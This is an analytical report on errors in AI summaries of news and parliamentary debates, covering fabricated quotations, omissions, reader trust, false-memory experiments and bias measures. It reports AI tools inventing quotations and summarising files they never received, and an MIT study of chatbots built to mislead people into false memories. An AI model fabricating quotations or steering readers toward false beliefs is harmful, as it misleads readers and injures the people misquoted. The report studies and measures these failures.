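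A newer test produced better results on a different task. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of questions built on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). This is good evidence that chatbots can reject a false premise, but the test did not measure whether they now quote people accurately or leave out less.

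### Quotations that reached print

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of AI mistakes in journalism. In one case from the list, the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, though he had not said the words (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*).

A claim-by-claim check could easily miss this kind of error. If the summary described Poilievre's position correctly, the source would support that description. But the quotation marks add a false claim, that he used those exact words. An evaluator has to check this separately by searching the source for the quoted words.

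The technology site Ars Technica published a similar error in February 2026. It retracted an article containing invented quotations from a real person, apologised, and fired the senior reporter who had co-written it, according to *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international register of AI incidents. The reporter had used ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. According to AI CERTs, he explained that the experiment had mistakenly produced paraphrases, and the article was withdrawn less than two hours after publication. The quotations were supposed to come from the quoted man's own writings, so anyone with access to those could have checked them.

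A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used AI to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received the article and made up the results. In May 2026 the newspaper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its rules allowed AI for research and summaries but not for writing articles, and required a journalist to process whatever a tool produced. The editor-in-chief said that neither rule had been followed. A language model may write a fluent summary of a document it never received, so a reporter needs to confirm that the tool has opened the file.

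The fourth case involved many more false quotations. Peter Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the European publisher Mediahuis, wrote a piece about *Columbia Journalism Review*'s project on the future of journalism and attributed invented remarks to eight people, none of whom appeared in the project. One of the eight later described the case in *Columbia Journalism Review*, which reports that 15 of the 53 posts on Vandermeersch's Substack newsletter contained fabricated quotations. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, who had relied on tools including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool without proper checks, according to the OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026).

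Public accounts of these cases explain how the writers obtained the false words better than they explain how editors missed them. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) gives a fuller picture of the editing of one book, published in May 2026. Rosenbaum describes using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but 26 quotations later failed scrutiny. Editors and proofreaders had challenged his citations, and obvious faults such as dead links were easy to catch, but some errors that read smoothly survived until a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation.

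Rosenbaum's account suggests that more of the usual editing would not have solved the problem. An editor who reads for sense is unlikely to question a well-written quotation that fits what the speaker might say. Comparing each quotation with its source, word for word, would have exposed the false ones at Ars Technica and Berlingske and in the piece about *Columbia Journalism Review*. This takes seconds when the source is searchable text. The checker must also confirm who said the words, because a search for the words alone would not have caught the error in the Svyrydenko remark.

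### Why corrections rarely show omissions

Tobitt's April 2026 version of Press Gazette's list has 12 entries, going back to 2023. Most concern fake authors, fake experts or undisclosed AI writing, and none concerns a relevant fact that an AI summary left out. The list is weak evidence about how much harm omissions do, because an error gets onto such a list only if somebody notices it and the publisher or another journalist makes it public. Both are much more likely for a false quotation than for an omission.

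A person who is falsely quoted in a summary knows at once that the words are false and has a strong reason to complain. A suspicious reader can search for the original, and the publisher can fix the mistake by removing a sentence. If a summary leaves out a resident's objection to a housing scheme, its readers do not know about the objection. The resident may notice, but an editor can reply that no report includes everything. Unless the omission makes the story misleading, the publisher's own rules may not require a correction.

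Correcting some types of error more often than others can greatly distort the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newsroom publishes 10 false quotations and 200 harmful omissions in a year, and corrects three of the quotations and one of the omissions. Its corrections page will show three times as many false quotations as omissions, although omissions were 20 times as common.

Journalists in the EBU audit checked for both kinds of error. They found significant gaps in context in 376 answers and significant faults in quotations in 128. Assistants' answers differ from edited news stories, so this roughly three-to-one ratio may not apply in a newsroom. But serious omissions are unlikely to be common in one setting and almost unknown in the other.

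Corrections also undercount false statements. In late 2022 the technology site CNET published 77 short financial explainers that its editors had produced with an AI tool. After one drew criticism for factual errors, CNET audited the whole set and issued corrections on 41, more than half. Many of the corrections were minor, such as completing company names, and the editor-in-chief said that only a small number of stories needed substantial correction. The editors who worked on the stories had not fixed these errors before publication.

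Fabrications about prominent people are probably the most likely to be noticed. The known cases involve a party leader, journalists and people who write online, who are all likely to see what is written about them and can easily get a reply heard. A resident misquoted in an automated newsletter about a council meeting may never see the error. Local summaries could therefore contain more false quotations and omissions than the public record suggests.

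The cases support part of the common argument, because they give editors good reason to treat a false quotation as a serious error. Fabricated quotations have reached print at organisations with editors and written rules, and several of the writers lost their jobs or were suspended. But we would expect to find no similar cases about omissions whether omissions were harmless or just hard to see, so the absence of such cases can't show which is true.

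A newsroom can audit its own output, as CNET did, but check for omissions as well as false statements. It should choose the AI-assisted summaries at random, because a sample of stories that drew complaints would have the same bias as the corrections page.

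## How readers respond to false and incomplete summaries

Research on readers only partly supports one argument against invented content, that a single exposed fabrication makes readers doubt the rest of a summary while an omission does not. People who use AI for news keep using it even though they know it makes mistakes. In experiments, many people who read a false detail later remember it as true, so an invention can do harm without reducing trust in the tool. Readers also rate some texts lower when facts and viewpoints are missing, even though they never saw the fuller version.

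### Trust and blame

The BBC published research on UK adults' views of AI assistants alongside the October 2025 audit of these tools. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half among under-35s, according to the EBU's press release. When people notice errors in an AI summary of the news, they blame news providers as well as AI developers, even if the assistant alone made the mistake. An assistant that invents a quotation and attributes it to a broadcaster can therefore reduce trust in that broadcaster.

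Readers transfer trust from publishers to AI tools in a similar way. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews that Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative conducted with 20 people. Participants scanned an answer's citations for outlets such as CNN, often without clicking them, and took a familiar name as a reason to believe the answer. Nick Hagar, who also led the TikTok study, said some participants called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI.

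All 20 participants preferred asking an AI tool to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes, and they still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories. The Center for News, Technology, and Innovation found similar preferences when it interviewed 53 people. Both samples are too small to represent all news readers. If the researchers interviewed only people who use AI for news, they would also have missed anyone who stopped using it after a bad error.

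People can use a tool without approving of it. Columbia Journalism Review cites a Reuters Institute report in which only 12% of respondents, on average, felt comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

Continuing to use a tool after finding an invented claim can be rational. In the earlier example, finding one nearly doubled the chance that the next claim would be false. But if a reader is already 95% sure that the tool is a poor one that invents 20% of its claims, finding another raises that chance only from 19% to 20%. Exposing a fabrication therefore reduces trust most when readers had considered the tool reliable.

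However, the interviews show that people tolerate knowing that AI makes mistakes in general, but not how the same people would react if they discovered that it had attributed to a particular councillor something they never said.

The interviews also weaken the premise that readers expect a summary to have gaps, because participants described AI tools as better at delivering comprehensive information. At the event where Hagar spoke, Marianne Aubin Le Quéré presented research showing that Google's AI summaries were shorter and less specific for questions about places with little local reporting, such as a request for a county's crime statistics. Readers who assume these summaries are comprehensive have no reason to look for what is missing.

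### A false detail about a filmed collision

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) examined the errors in AI summaries of a video and the effect of a false summary on people who had watched it. They used two animated 25-second clips in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference between the clips is the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield ("give way") sign in the other.

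The team first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words. Each model summarised each clip five times, which produced 20 summaries, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Nineteen of them did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added things that the video did not show, such as extra vehicles.

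Leaving out the collision changes the meaning of the rest of the summary, because a reader who learns only that a car and a pedestrian came to the same junction will assume that nothing happened. The models wrote the required 300 words or more and still didn't report the main event. But the sample was only two short clips and one prompt, and describing a silent animation is a different task from summarising a transcript. The result is a reason for caution about tools that summarise video, but it can't be used to estimate how often meeting summaries omit the main decision.

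For the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-choice questions, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers analysed 328 sets of answers after removing people who failed attention checks. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. Asked whether it was day or night in the video, 96.6% of participants answered correctly, so they had not forgotten the video as a whole.

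The researchers added the false sign by editing AI-written summaries. They replaced the sentences on details that differed between the clips with text from other AI outputs, so that someone who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign. The experiment therefore measured the effect of false content. It did not test how leaving the collision out of a summary affects people's memory, although news reports often present the two findings together.

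Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people accepted a false detail in a summary at the same rate whether they believed a person or an AI model had written it. Familiarity with AI and trust in it made no difference either. On this evidence, an "AI-generated" label offers readers little protection against false details, though it may still be fair disclosure.

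The gap of 39 percentage points probably overstates how much a false summary alone would distort memory. Part of the gap could come from the accurate summary, which may have reminded people of the correct sign. The timing may also have strengthened the effect, because participants read the summary in the same session as the test. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a similar accident and then gave some of them false information about the sign. According to SmarterArticles, the false information had more effect when people received it just before the test than immediately after the slides.

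It is also unclear whether the false sign replaced people's memory or whether they trusted the written account over a vague recollection. Either way, a reporter who sat through a council meeting and reads a faulty AI summary before writing may repeat the error despite having heard what was said. This weakens a safeguard many newsrooms rely on, because a person who attended the event is not always an independent check on the summary.

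### False memories from summaries and chatbots

In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 180 participants read an article and divided them into five groups. One group received nothing more, one read an honest summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The misleading summaries and chatbots mixed false points with true ones.

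Participants then answered 15 questions about whether certain points had appeared in the article, ten about its real key points and five about the false ones, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This result is a reason for extra care with tools that let reporters question a document. However, the experimenters designed these chatbots to mislead, while an ordinary assistant makes mistakes without steering the conversation towards them.

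Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports that people given a misleading summary or conversation retained less of the real information and were less confident in what they recalled correctly. This lends some support to the idea that an invented claim damages the rest of a summary, even before anyone exposes it. But if the false claims took up space that the honest summary gave to true ones, omission would explain part of the loss.

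An earlier experiment from the same laboratory suggests that false memories can last. The researchers showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a chatbot built on a language model formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and the number had not fallen a week later. The experiment used leading questions rather than summaries, but if false details from a news summary last as long, many readers will still believe them when a correction appears.

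AI summaries can also help people learn. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people read historical summaries written by AI or by humans. Those who read the AI versions recalled more facts. The findings are compatible, since readers can learn false claims along with true ones from a summary that is easy to absorb.

### What readers notice when facts disappear

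Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, come closer to testing omissions. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and passed it through a chain of 100 AI steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous version and an instruction to share its important parts. They ran the chain 100 times.

The article contained 26 details marked in advance. On average, 8.8 remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. The city's name remained in every run, but quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared quickly. Their half-lives, the number of steps until half of them were gone, ranged from one to three.

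Few newsrooms would pass a story through 100 models, but two or three passes are realistic. One tool might summarise a transcript, a second might shorten the summary for a newsletter, and a reader's assistant might condense the newsletter. At the rates in this experiment, many quotations and hedges would be gone after those three steps. In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan says its budget is likely to increase. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that a chain of models can turn a forecast like this into a plain assertion. If the chain also drops the councilman's name, the claim loses its attribution, and it may be that no single model fully caused the loss.

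The researchers then recruited about 200 people to read either the original article or a version from the end of the chain. Readers of the original answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly (81%), while readers of the relayed version answered 1.69 correctly (42%).

The paper's table gives the first score as 3.49 instead of 3.24. The 3.49 is almost certainly misplaced, because the text reports it as the same group's rating of how sufficient the information was, on a scale from one to seven. The table also gives a standard deviation of 1.34, which would be possible with an average of 3.49 on a four-question test only if practically everyone had scored zero or four. The lower score of 1.69 is sound, since it matches the results for the four separate questions.

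The fall in recall mainly reflects what the models deleted, since people cannot recall facts they never read. Among readers of the relayed version, 88% knew what share of residents supported the renovation and 78% knew its cost, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create and 1% could identify the councilman who opposed it.

The readers' ratings are more informative about trust, and they show that readers can mark a text down for what it omits even when nothing in it is invented. Readers of the relayed article gave it 2.9 out of 7 for sufficient information, compared with 3.5 for the original, so they had some sense that it was incomplete, perhaps because of its length. Their support for the library project did not change significantly. In another part of the study, people read a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The average rating for presenting both sides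 fairly fell from 6.5 for the original to 4.5 for the relayed version.

Losing detail can make a text more convincing. The researchers had models relay two passages about artificial sweeteners, one full of hedges and one very assertive, and the models moved both towards a moderate tone. Trust in the hedged passage rose from 3.6 to 4.3 out of seven, and trust in the assertive one rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The originals were deliberately extreme, so readers may simply have preferred more normal prose. Still, the hedged passage became more credible as it lost its expressions of doubt, so an editor cannot rely on readers to object when a summary drops a qualifier.

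### Influence on people who prefer other sources

People's stated trust in summaries is a poor guide to how much summaries influence them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *First Impressions* (2026), using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. In the study, 278 people rated four products three times each, first after reading the product's description, then after reading either the AI summary or the customer reviews, and finally after reading the other. Some summaries were positive and some were negative.

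Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and when the two conflicted, their ratings followed the reviews more closely. But the summaries also shifted their opinions, especially when read first, and participants often underestimated this influence. Reviews could change an opinion formed from the summary, but a summary could not change an opinion formed from the reviews. A reporter who reads the summary first may therefore undo some of its influence by going back to the source.

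The influence can be large. In another experiment, people said they would buy a product in 83.7% of cases after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews and in 52.3% after reading the reviews themselves, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Choosing a product differs from judging a council's decision, so we can't predict the effect of a news summary from these figures. AI summaries also influenced people's attitudes outside shopping, in an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*).

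### An experiment that would compare the two errors

None of these experiments compares an omission with an invention of equal importance in a news summary. In the collision experiment, adding a group whose summary did not mention the road sign would have been a start. The researchers could then have separated the harm done by the false sign from the help given by the correct one.

A test for news would need to make the two errors equal in size, for example by choosing errors that lead to the same false belief. The table shows such errors for the council's housing decision and includes the bus shelter as a fact whose omission misleads nobody.

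| Version of the summary | Housing scheme | Bus shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The council approved the scheme on condition that the developer first cleans up the soil. | The council approved a new bus shelter. |
| Omission | The council approved the scheme. | No mention |
| Invention | The council approved the scheme and said building could start at once. | The council rejected a new bus shelter. |

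For the housing scheme, the omission and the invention both suggest that building can begin. If readers respond differently to them, the likely cause is how the summary misled them rather than what they came to believe. For the bus shelter, the invention creates a false belief but the omission does not, which is true of most ordinary omissions.

Each participant would read one version, in which the rest of the summary was accurate. The researchers would ask what the council had decided, how sure the participant was, and whether they would check the recording before repeating the story. They would then tell half of each error group about the error and show them the relevant moment in the recording. Finally, everyone would rate the summary's other claims, the tool and the publisher.

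The first set of answers would measure the harm of an error that nobody has pointed out, and the ratings would measure how much trust readers lose once they learn of it. If trust fell equally after omissions and false claims were revealed, the premise about doubt would give no reason to prefer omissions, and the case for preferring them would rest on injury to named people and the difficulty of correcting false claims. A follow-up a week later could test whether the correction had worked and whether participants would use the tool again.

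The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of one-fifth of a standard deviation. Each fact requires five groups, one for the accurate version and two for each error, for a total of nearly 2,000 people. The researchers should also use several meetings, because reactions to a housing vote may depend on how strongly people feel about housing. Working reporters would need a separate trial, since they have a professional reason to open the recording and may treat a gap as a lead.

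## Summaries of parliamentary and public debate

A reader of the housing story mainly needs to know what the council decided. A summary of the debate before the vote also has to report who argued for what, because voters want to know where their own councillor stood. If the summary leaves out the only councillor who opposed the scheme because of flood risk, readers will assume that nobody raised that objection.

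Misattribution also matters more in a debate. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, notes that a missing word lowers recall, whereas a misattributed one can attach a commitment to the wrong person. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, counts speaker misattribution as hallucination. A vaguer line, such as "members raised objections", keeps the argument but omits who made it.

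### Inclusion bias and hallucination bias

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) distinguishes group bias in whom a summariser leaves out from group bias in whom it invents. A summariser has *inclusion bias* if, among people equally prominent in the source, belonging to a group changes a person's chance of appearing in the summary. It has *hallucination bias* if the people it invents come disproportionately from one group.

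Researchers tested seven models, all now old, on news articles in which they had swapped names, pronouns and titles to make people male or female. In their summaries, the models mentioned men and women from the articles about equally often, but most of the people they added who were not in the articles were men. The largest model, Llama-2 70B, added 259 men and 26 women. The men included Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. A tool that omits men and women at similar rates can therefore still be biased in whom it adds.

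Steen and Markert wanted a summariser to reflect its source without amplifying any imbalance in it. By that standard, if men make 80% of the speeches in a debate, a summary in which 80% of the speakers are men is unbiased, although someone who wants equal representation would call it biased.

### Scoring a summary speaker by speaker

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, adapted these definitions to debates. They used the term "hallucination bias" more broadly, to cover cases where a summary distorts what real members of one group said more than what members of other groups said. To measure it, they started from BERTScore, a common score for comparing texts.

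BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, so "pastries" and "cakes" get similar lists. The program then looks for the closest match to each token in the other text:

- *BERTScore precision* = the average similarity of each summary token to its closest match in the source.
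- *BERTScore recall* = the average similarity of each source token to its closest match in the summary.
- *BERTScore F1* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

This kind of precision doesn't test relevance, so it is closer to a support rate. But it measures resemblance rather than support, so the summary sentence "Paul supports the plan" can score well against the source sentence "Paul opposes the plan". In a debate, a token in the summary can also match a word from any speaker, including the wrong one.

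Cunningham and colleagues score each speaker separately. A language model, Qwen3, extracts everything the summary attributes to one speaker, including the issues, position, arguments and proposals. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with what the speaker said. If the summary mentions an objection without naming the objector, the reconstruction will lack it, so both lost attribution and omission lower the score.

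An invented debate about office spending illustrates the difference. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary | BERTScore for the whole summary | Average of the speakers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

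Scoring the whole summary ranks the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that swaps two speakers' opinions, while scoring by speaker ranks it only slightly above both faulty summaries. A low speaker score is therefore poor evidence that a particular summary is wrong. Speaker scores are better for comparing groups of speakers, since paraphrasing should lower everyone's score by a similar amount.

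Even the better score penalises the two faults almost equally, giving 0.51 to the summary that omits Ringo and 0.50 to the one that swaps John's and Paul's opinions. A missing speaker scores zero, so John and Paul must average about 0.77 in the first summary. If Ringo keeps 0.77 in the second, John and Paul must average about 0.37. The score therefore penalises leaving a speaker out more than giving that speaker somebody else's opinion, contrary to the common argument, and the totals are close only because the swap affects two people.

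Measuring precision and recall separately solves this, because leaving Ringo out lowers only recall, whereas reversing John and Paul lowers precision too. But the evaluator has to decide what precision to give a speaker the summary makes no claims about. Standard BERTScore software gives an empty text zero for both measures, which treats an omitted speaker as if the summary had misrepresented them. Cunningham and colleagues gave omitted speakers a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, because the summary had attributed nothing false to them.

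Giving omitted speakers a precision of 1 can inflate the average for a summary that leaves people out. Suppose a summary mentions all ten speakers from one party and six of ten from another, with a precision of 0.6 for each speaker it mentions. The first party averages 0.6, but the second averages 0.76 because its four omitted speakers each count as 1. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the share of speakers omitted and averaging precision over the rest.

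The reconstruction step seems reliable. Three people checked Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate and complete. When the researchers used other models for this step on 147 speeches, the scores correlated at 0.74 or higher for every pair of models.

### Speaking order, language and party

The main test used 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups in 50 European Parliament debates. Five models summarised each debate in four ways, from both the official English translation and the original multilingual transcript, producing 2,000 summaries.

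The debates are from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped producing official translations of its transcripts. The models may have seen these speeches in training, so they could perform differently on a new debate.

The researchers measured the effect of speaking order by fitting a curve for each model, logit(score) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x², where x runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end. The table gives the scores that their published coefficients predict for the first, middle and last speakers. In the single-pass summaries, the model read the whole debate at once. The staged summaries use the more elaborate of two methods described below.

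| Model | Single pass: first | Middle | Last | Staged: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

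In a single pass, the Claude models represented early speakers best, and the two small models favoured the end of the debate. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 ignored many of the speakers in the middle. GPT-5's scores fell only slightly over the debate. The order effect is therefore not inevitable, and later models may show even less of it, though a newsroom should check this on its own transcripts.

Speakers of languages other than English scored lower, particularly in the Claude summaries, but speaking order had a larger effect. The gap also appeared when the models worked from the official English translations, so difficulty reading the original language cannot fully explain it. Two other factors could lower a speaker's score even if the summariser treated everyone alike. The Parliament often translates through an intermediate language, which can lose detail, and the BERTScore model may be worse at comparing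 an English summary with a speech in a less common language.

The Claude models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others. This was mainly a difference in recall, with the summaries including more of what those parties' speakers had said rather than distorting what the others had said. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern in its staged summaries, but its single-pass summaries omitted too many people for the researchers to compare parties.

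The evidence of inclusion bias is stronger than the evidence that hallucination bias is absent. BERTScore precision can stay high when a summary reverses a speaker's position but keeps most of the words, and giving omitted speakers a precision of 1 makes the comparison harder to interpret. The analysis also adjusted for when people spoke but not for the style of their speeches, so some parties' speeches may have been easier to condense.

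### Asking for equal treatment, and summarising in stages

Cunningham and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling the model to give equal attention to all speakers, but it had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any of the five models. It also lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate. The coefficients predict a fall from 0.42 to 0.28 for a speaker in the middle. Perhaps GPT-5 mentioned everyone too briefly to convey much of what they had said, but the researchers did not test why the scores fell.

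Summarising in stages worked better. In the simpler of the two staged methods, the model first summarises each speech under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal, and then merges these summaries into one. The more elaborate method adds a step in between, in which the model condenses the entries from all the speeches one heading at a time.

The elaborate method reduced the order effect in all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4, the predicted score for a middle speaker rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38. The simpler method didn't significantly change the pattern for the Claude models, and it increased the small models' bias towards the end. With Phi-4, the last speaker's predicted score was 0.55 and a middle speaker's was 0.08.

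Staging did not remove the party and language differences. Using a better model helped middle speakers more than staging did, with GPT-5 scoring 0.42 for them in a single pass. Some of GPT-5's lead could come from longer summaries, as in the meeting tests.

### Whether the arguments survive

A summary can name every speaker and still misrepresent the debate, for example by including three arguments for a proposal but only one of the four against it. To detect this, *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compares the arguments in a debate with those in its summary.

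Their method starts from the numbered provisions that the parliament is debating. A language model decides whether one statement in a pair supports the other, attacks it or does neither. The researchers use this process to map the arguments leading to each provision, once from the transcript and once from the summary. Each provision then gets a strength between 0 and 1, where above 0.5 means net support and below 0.5 means net opposition.

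In their examples, every provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and every argument with 0.2. Two supporting arguments with strengths a and b combine to a + b − ab, so each additional argument adds a little less. Opposing arguments combine in the same way. If S is the combined support and O the combined opposition, the provision's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − O).

Suppose councillors give three separate reasons for the housing scheme and four against. Then S is 0.49, O is 0.59 and the scheme's strength is 0.45, which is slight opposition. If a summary keeps the three reasons in favour but only one against, the strength rises to 0.64, which is clear support. The omissions have changed the meaning of the debate, but a claim-by-claim check would pass the summary because the councillors made every argument in it.

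Something similar happened in a real debate on globalisation, where one provision called for the EU to continue its programme of improving regulation. The provision had a strength of 0.47 in the transcript but 0.89 in a summary by Claude Haiku, which kept three supporting arguments and one opposing argument. In a summary by Claude Sonnet, which kept more of the opposition, its strength was 0.54.

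In the two debates for which the researchers report detailed results, the summaries preserved the direction of the balance for only 19–53% of provisions, although their BERTScores were all between 0.82 and 0.84. Haiku's summary of the second debate kept no provision's strength within 0.1 of the original.

The 19–53% range probably exaggerates the problem. Under the researchers' rule, a provision with a strength of 0.5 in the debate has to stay at exactly 0.5 in the summary. Four of the seven provisions they list had strengths that round to 0.50, and Sonnet's summary moved one of these only to 0.52. But Haiku's summary moved all four to at least 0.90, which rounding can't explain. A strength of 0.5 can also mean that the arguments were evenly balanced or that nobody made any.

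Sorting the arguments is also difficult. People who classified pairs of statements for the study agreed 76.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the maps, matched the human labels in 68% of cases. The method is promising for finding one-sided summaries, but an editor should read the arguments behind a score before acting on it.

In a note on possible future measures, Cunningham and colleagues write that high precision seems more important than high recall for arguments. They give the common reason that a summary must leave some arguments out but should not invent any. In their example, however, the summary was misleading because it left out most of the opposition.

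### Exact quotations and proportionate space

Some developers have built protections against these errors into their tools. Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, present ParliamentRAG, which answers questions about debates in the Italian Chamber of Deputies. It finds relevant passages, writes a section on each of the ten parliamentary groups, and states when it has no evidence for one. For each quotation, the language model inserts only a marker giving the passage's position in the official record, and ordinary software copies the words from there.

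The researchers compared ParliamentRAG with Google's NotebookLM on 15 policy topics. All of ParliamentRAG's quotations matched the record word for word, but about 5% of NotebookLM's did not. On average, ParliamentRAG quoted members of 97% of the parliamentary groups and NotebookLM 95%. NotebookLM gave every group a section, but some of those sections had no quotations from the group's members. NotebookLM's task was easier in one respect, because the researchers had already selected the passages it worked from.

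Copying quotations prevents altered wording, but a genuine quotation can still be misleading out of context, and the model can still misdescribe a speaker's position in the sentences around it. A summary that covers every party can also omit views within a party. ParliamentRAG chooses one main representative for each group, using evidence such as committee membership and past speeches, so it could leave out a backbencher who disagrees with the party.

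Six parliamentary journalists, staff and policy analysts rated the two systems without knowing which was which. They gave almost the same ratings for quotation relevance and for overall satisfaction, which averaged 4.24 out of five for ParliamentRAG and 4.27 for NotebookLM. The quotation error rate is a better guide for a newsroom than these ratings, because readers cannot tell when a fluent quotation differs from the record.

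A speaker's exact wording can also convey part of their position. For example, the altered "savage pay cuts" quotation in the EBU audit kept the topic but softened the accusation. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) presents a way to keep more of this morally charged language in news summaries while maintaining their overall quality.

Parliaments have started to specify what they want from AI summary tools. *Creation of draft summary reports based on transcripts of parliamentary sessions* (2024), from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, sets out a plan by the Italian Senate. The Senate would measure success by a low rate of hallucinations, user satisfaction, time saved, and "proportional and accurate" summaries. Each summary must identify who made each speech and give it space in proportion to its length. A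 member of staff must review the draft and correct errors and omissions.

The plan sets no numerical targets and does not count omitted speakers separately. Allocating words only in proportion to speaking time would not protect these speakers either. In a 500-word summary of a three-hour debate, a resident who spoke for one minute would get about three words, too few to state an objection. A summary needs a minimum number of words for each distinct position, as well as a rule for dividing the rest.

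Giving opposing views equal space can also mislead readers. *WARP* (2026), which describes a system for summarising public opinion, tested instructions for an AI judge that count it as misleading to give a 10% minority and a 70% majority equal weight. A writer can often keep a minority view on record without exaggerating its support by mentioning it briefly and stating how many people held it, as in "One of the 12 speakers opposed the scheme because of flood risk."

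### Minority views in public consultations

In a public consultation, a government asks anyone interested to comment on a proposal. Most respondents are not public figures, so a summary usually needs to preserve the range of views rather than every name. But leaving out a group can remove information that nobody else provides. *DOCKET* (2026) found that no single group covered all the concerns raised in comments on proposed US regulations. Industry mainly raised costs, law firms raised the agency's legal authority, and unions raised safety.

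*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represent minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They had each model summarise each set, then used a small model trained on human ratings to score from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion.

The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. People who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These scored 0.03 lower on average for tariffs and 0.04 lower for AI.

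When the researchers chose opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001–0.002, so the difference in group sizes doesn't explain the results. The two methods picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%, yet both groups scored lower.

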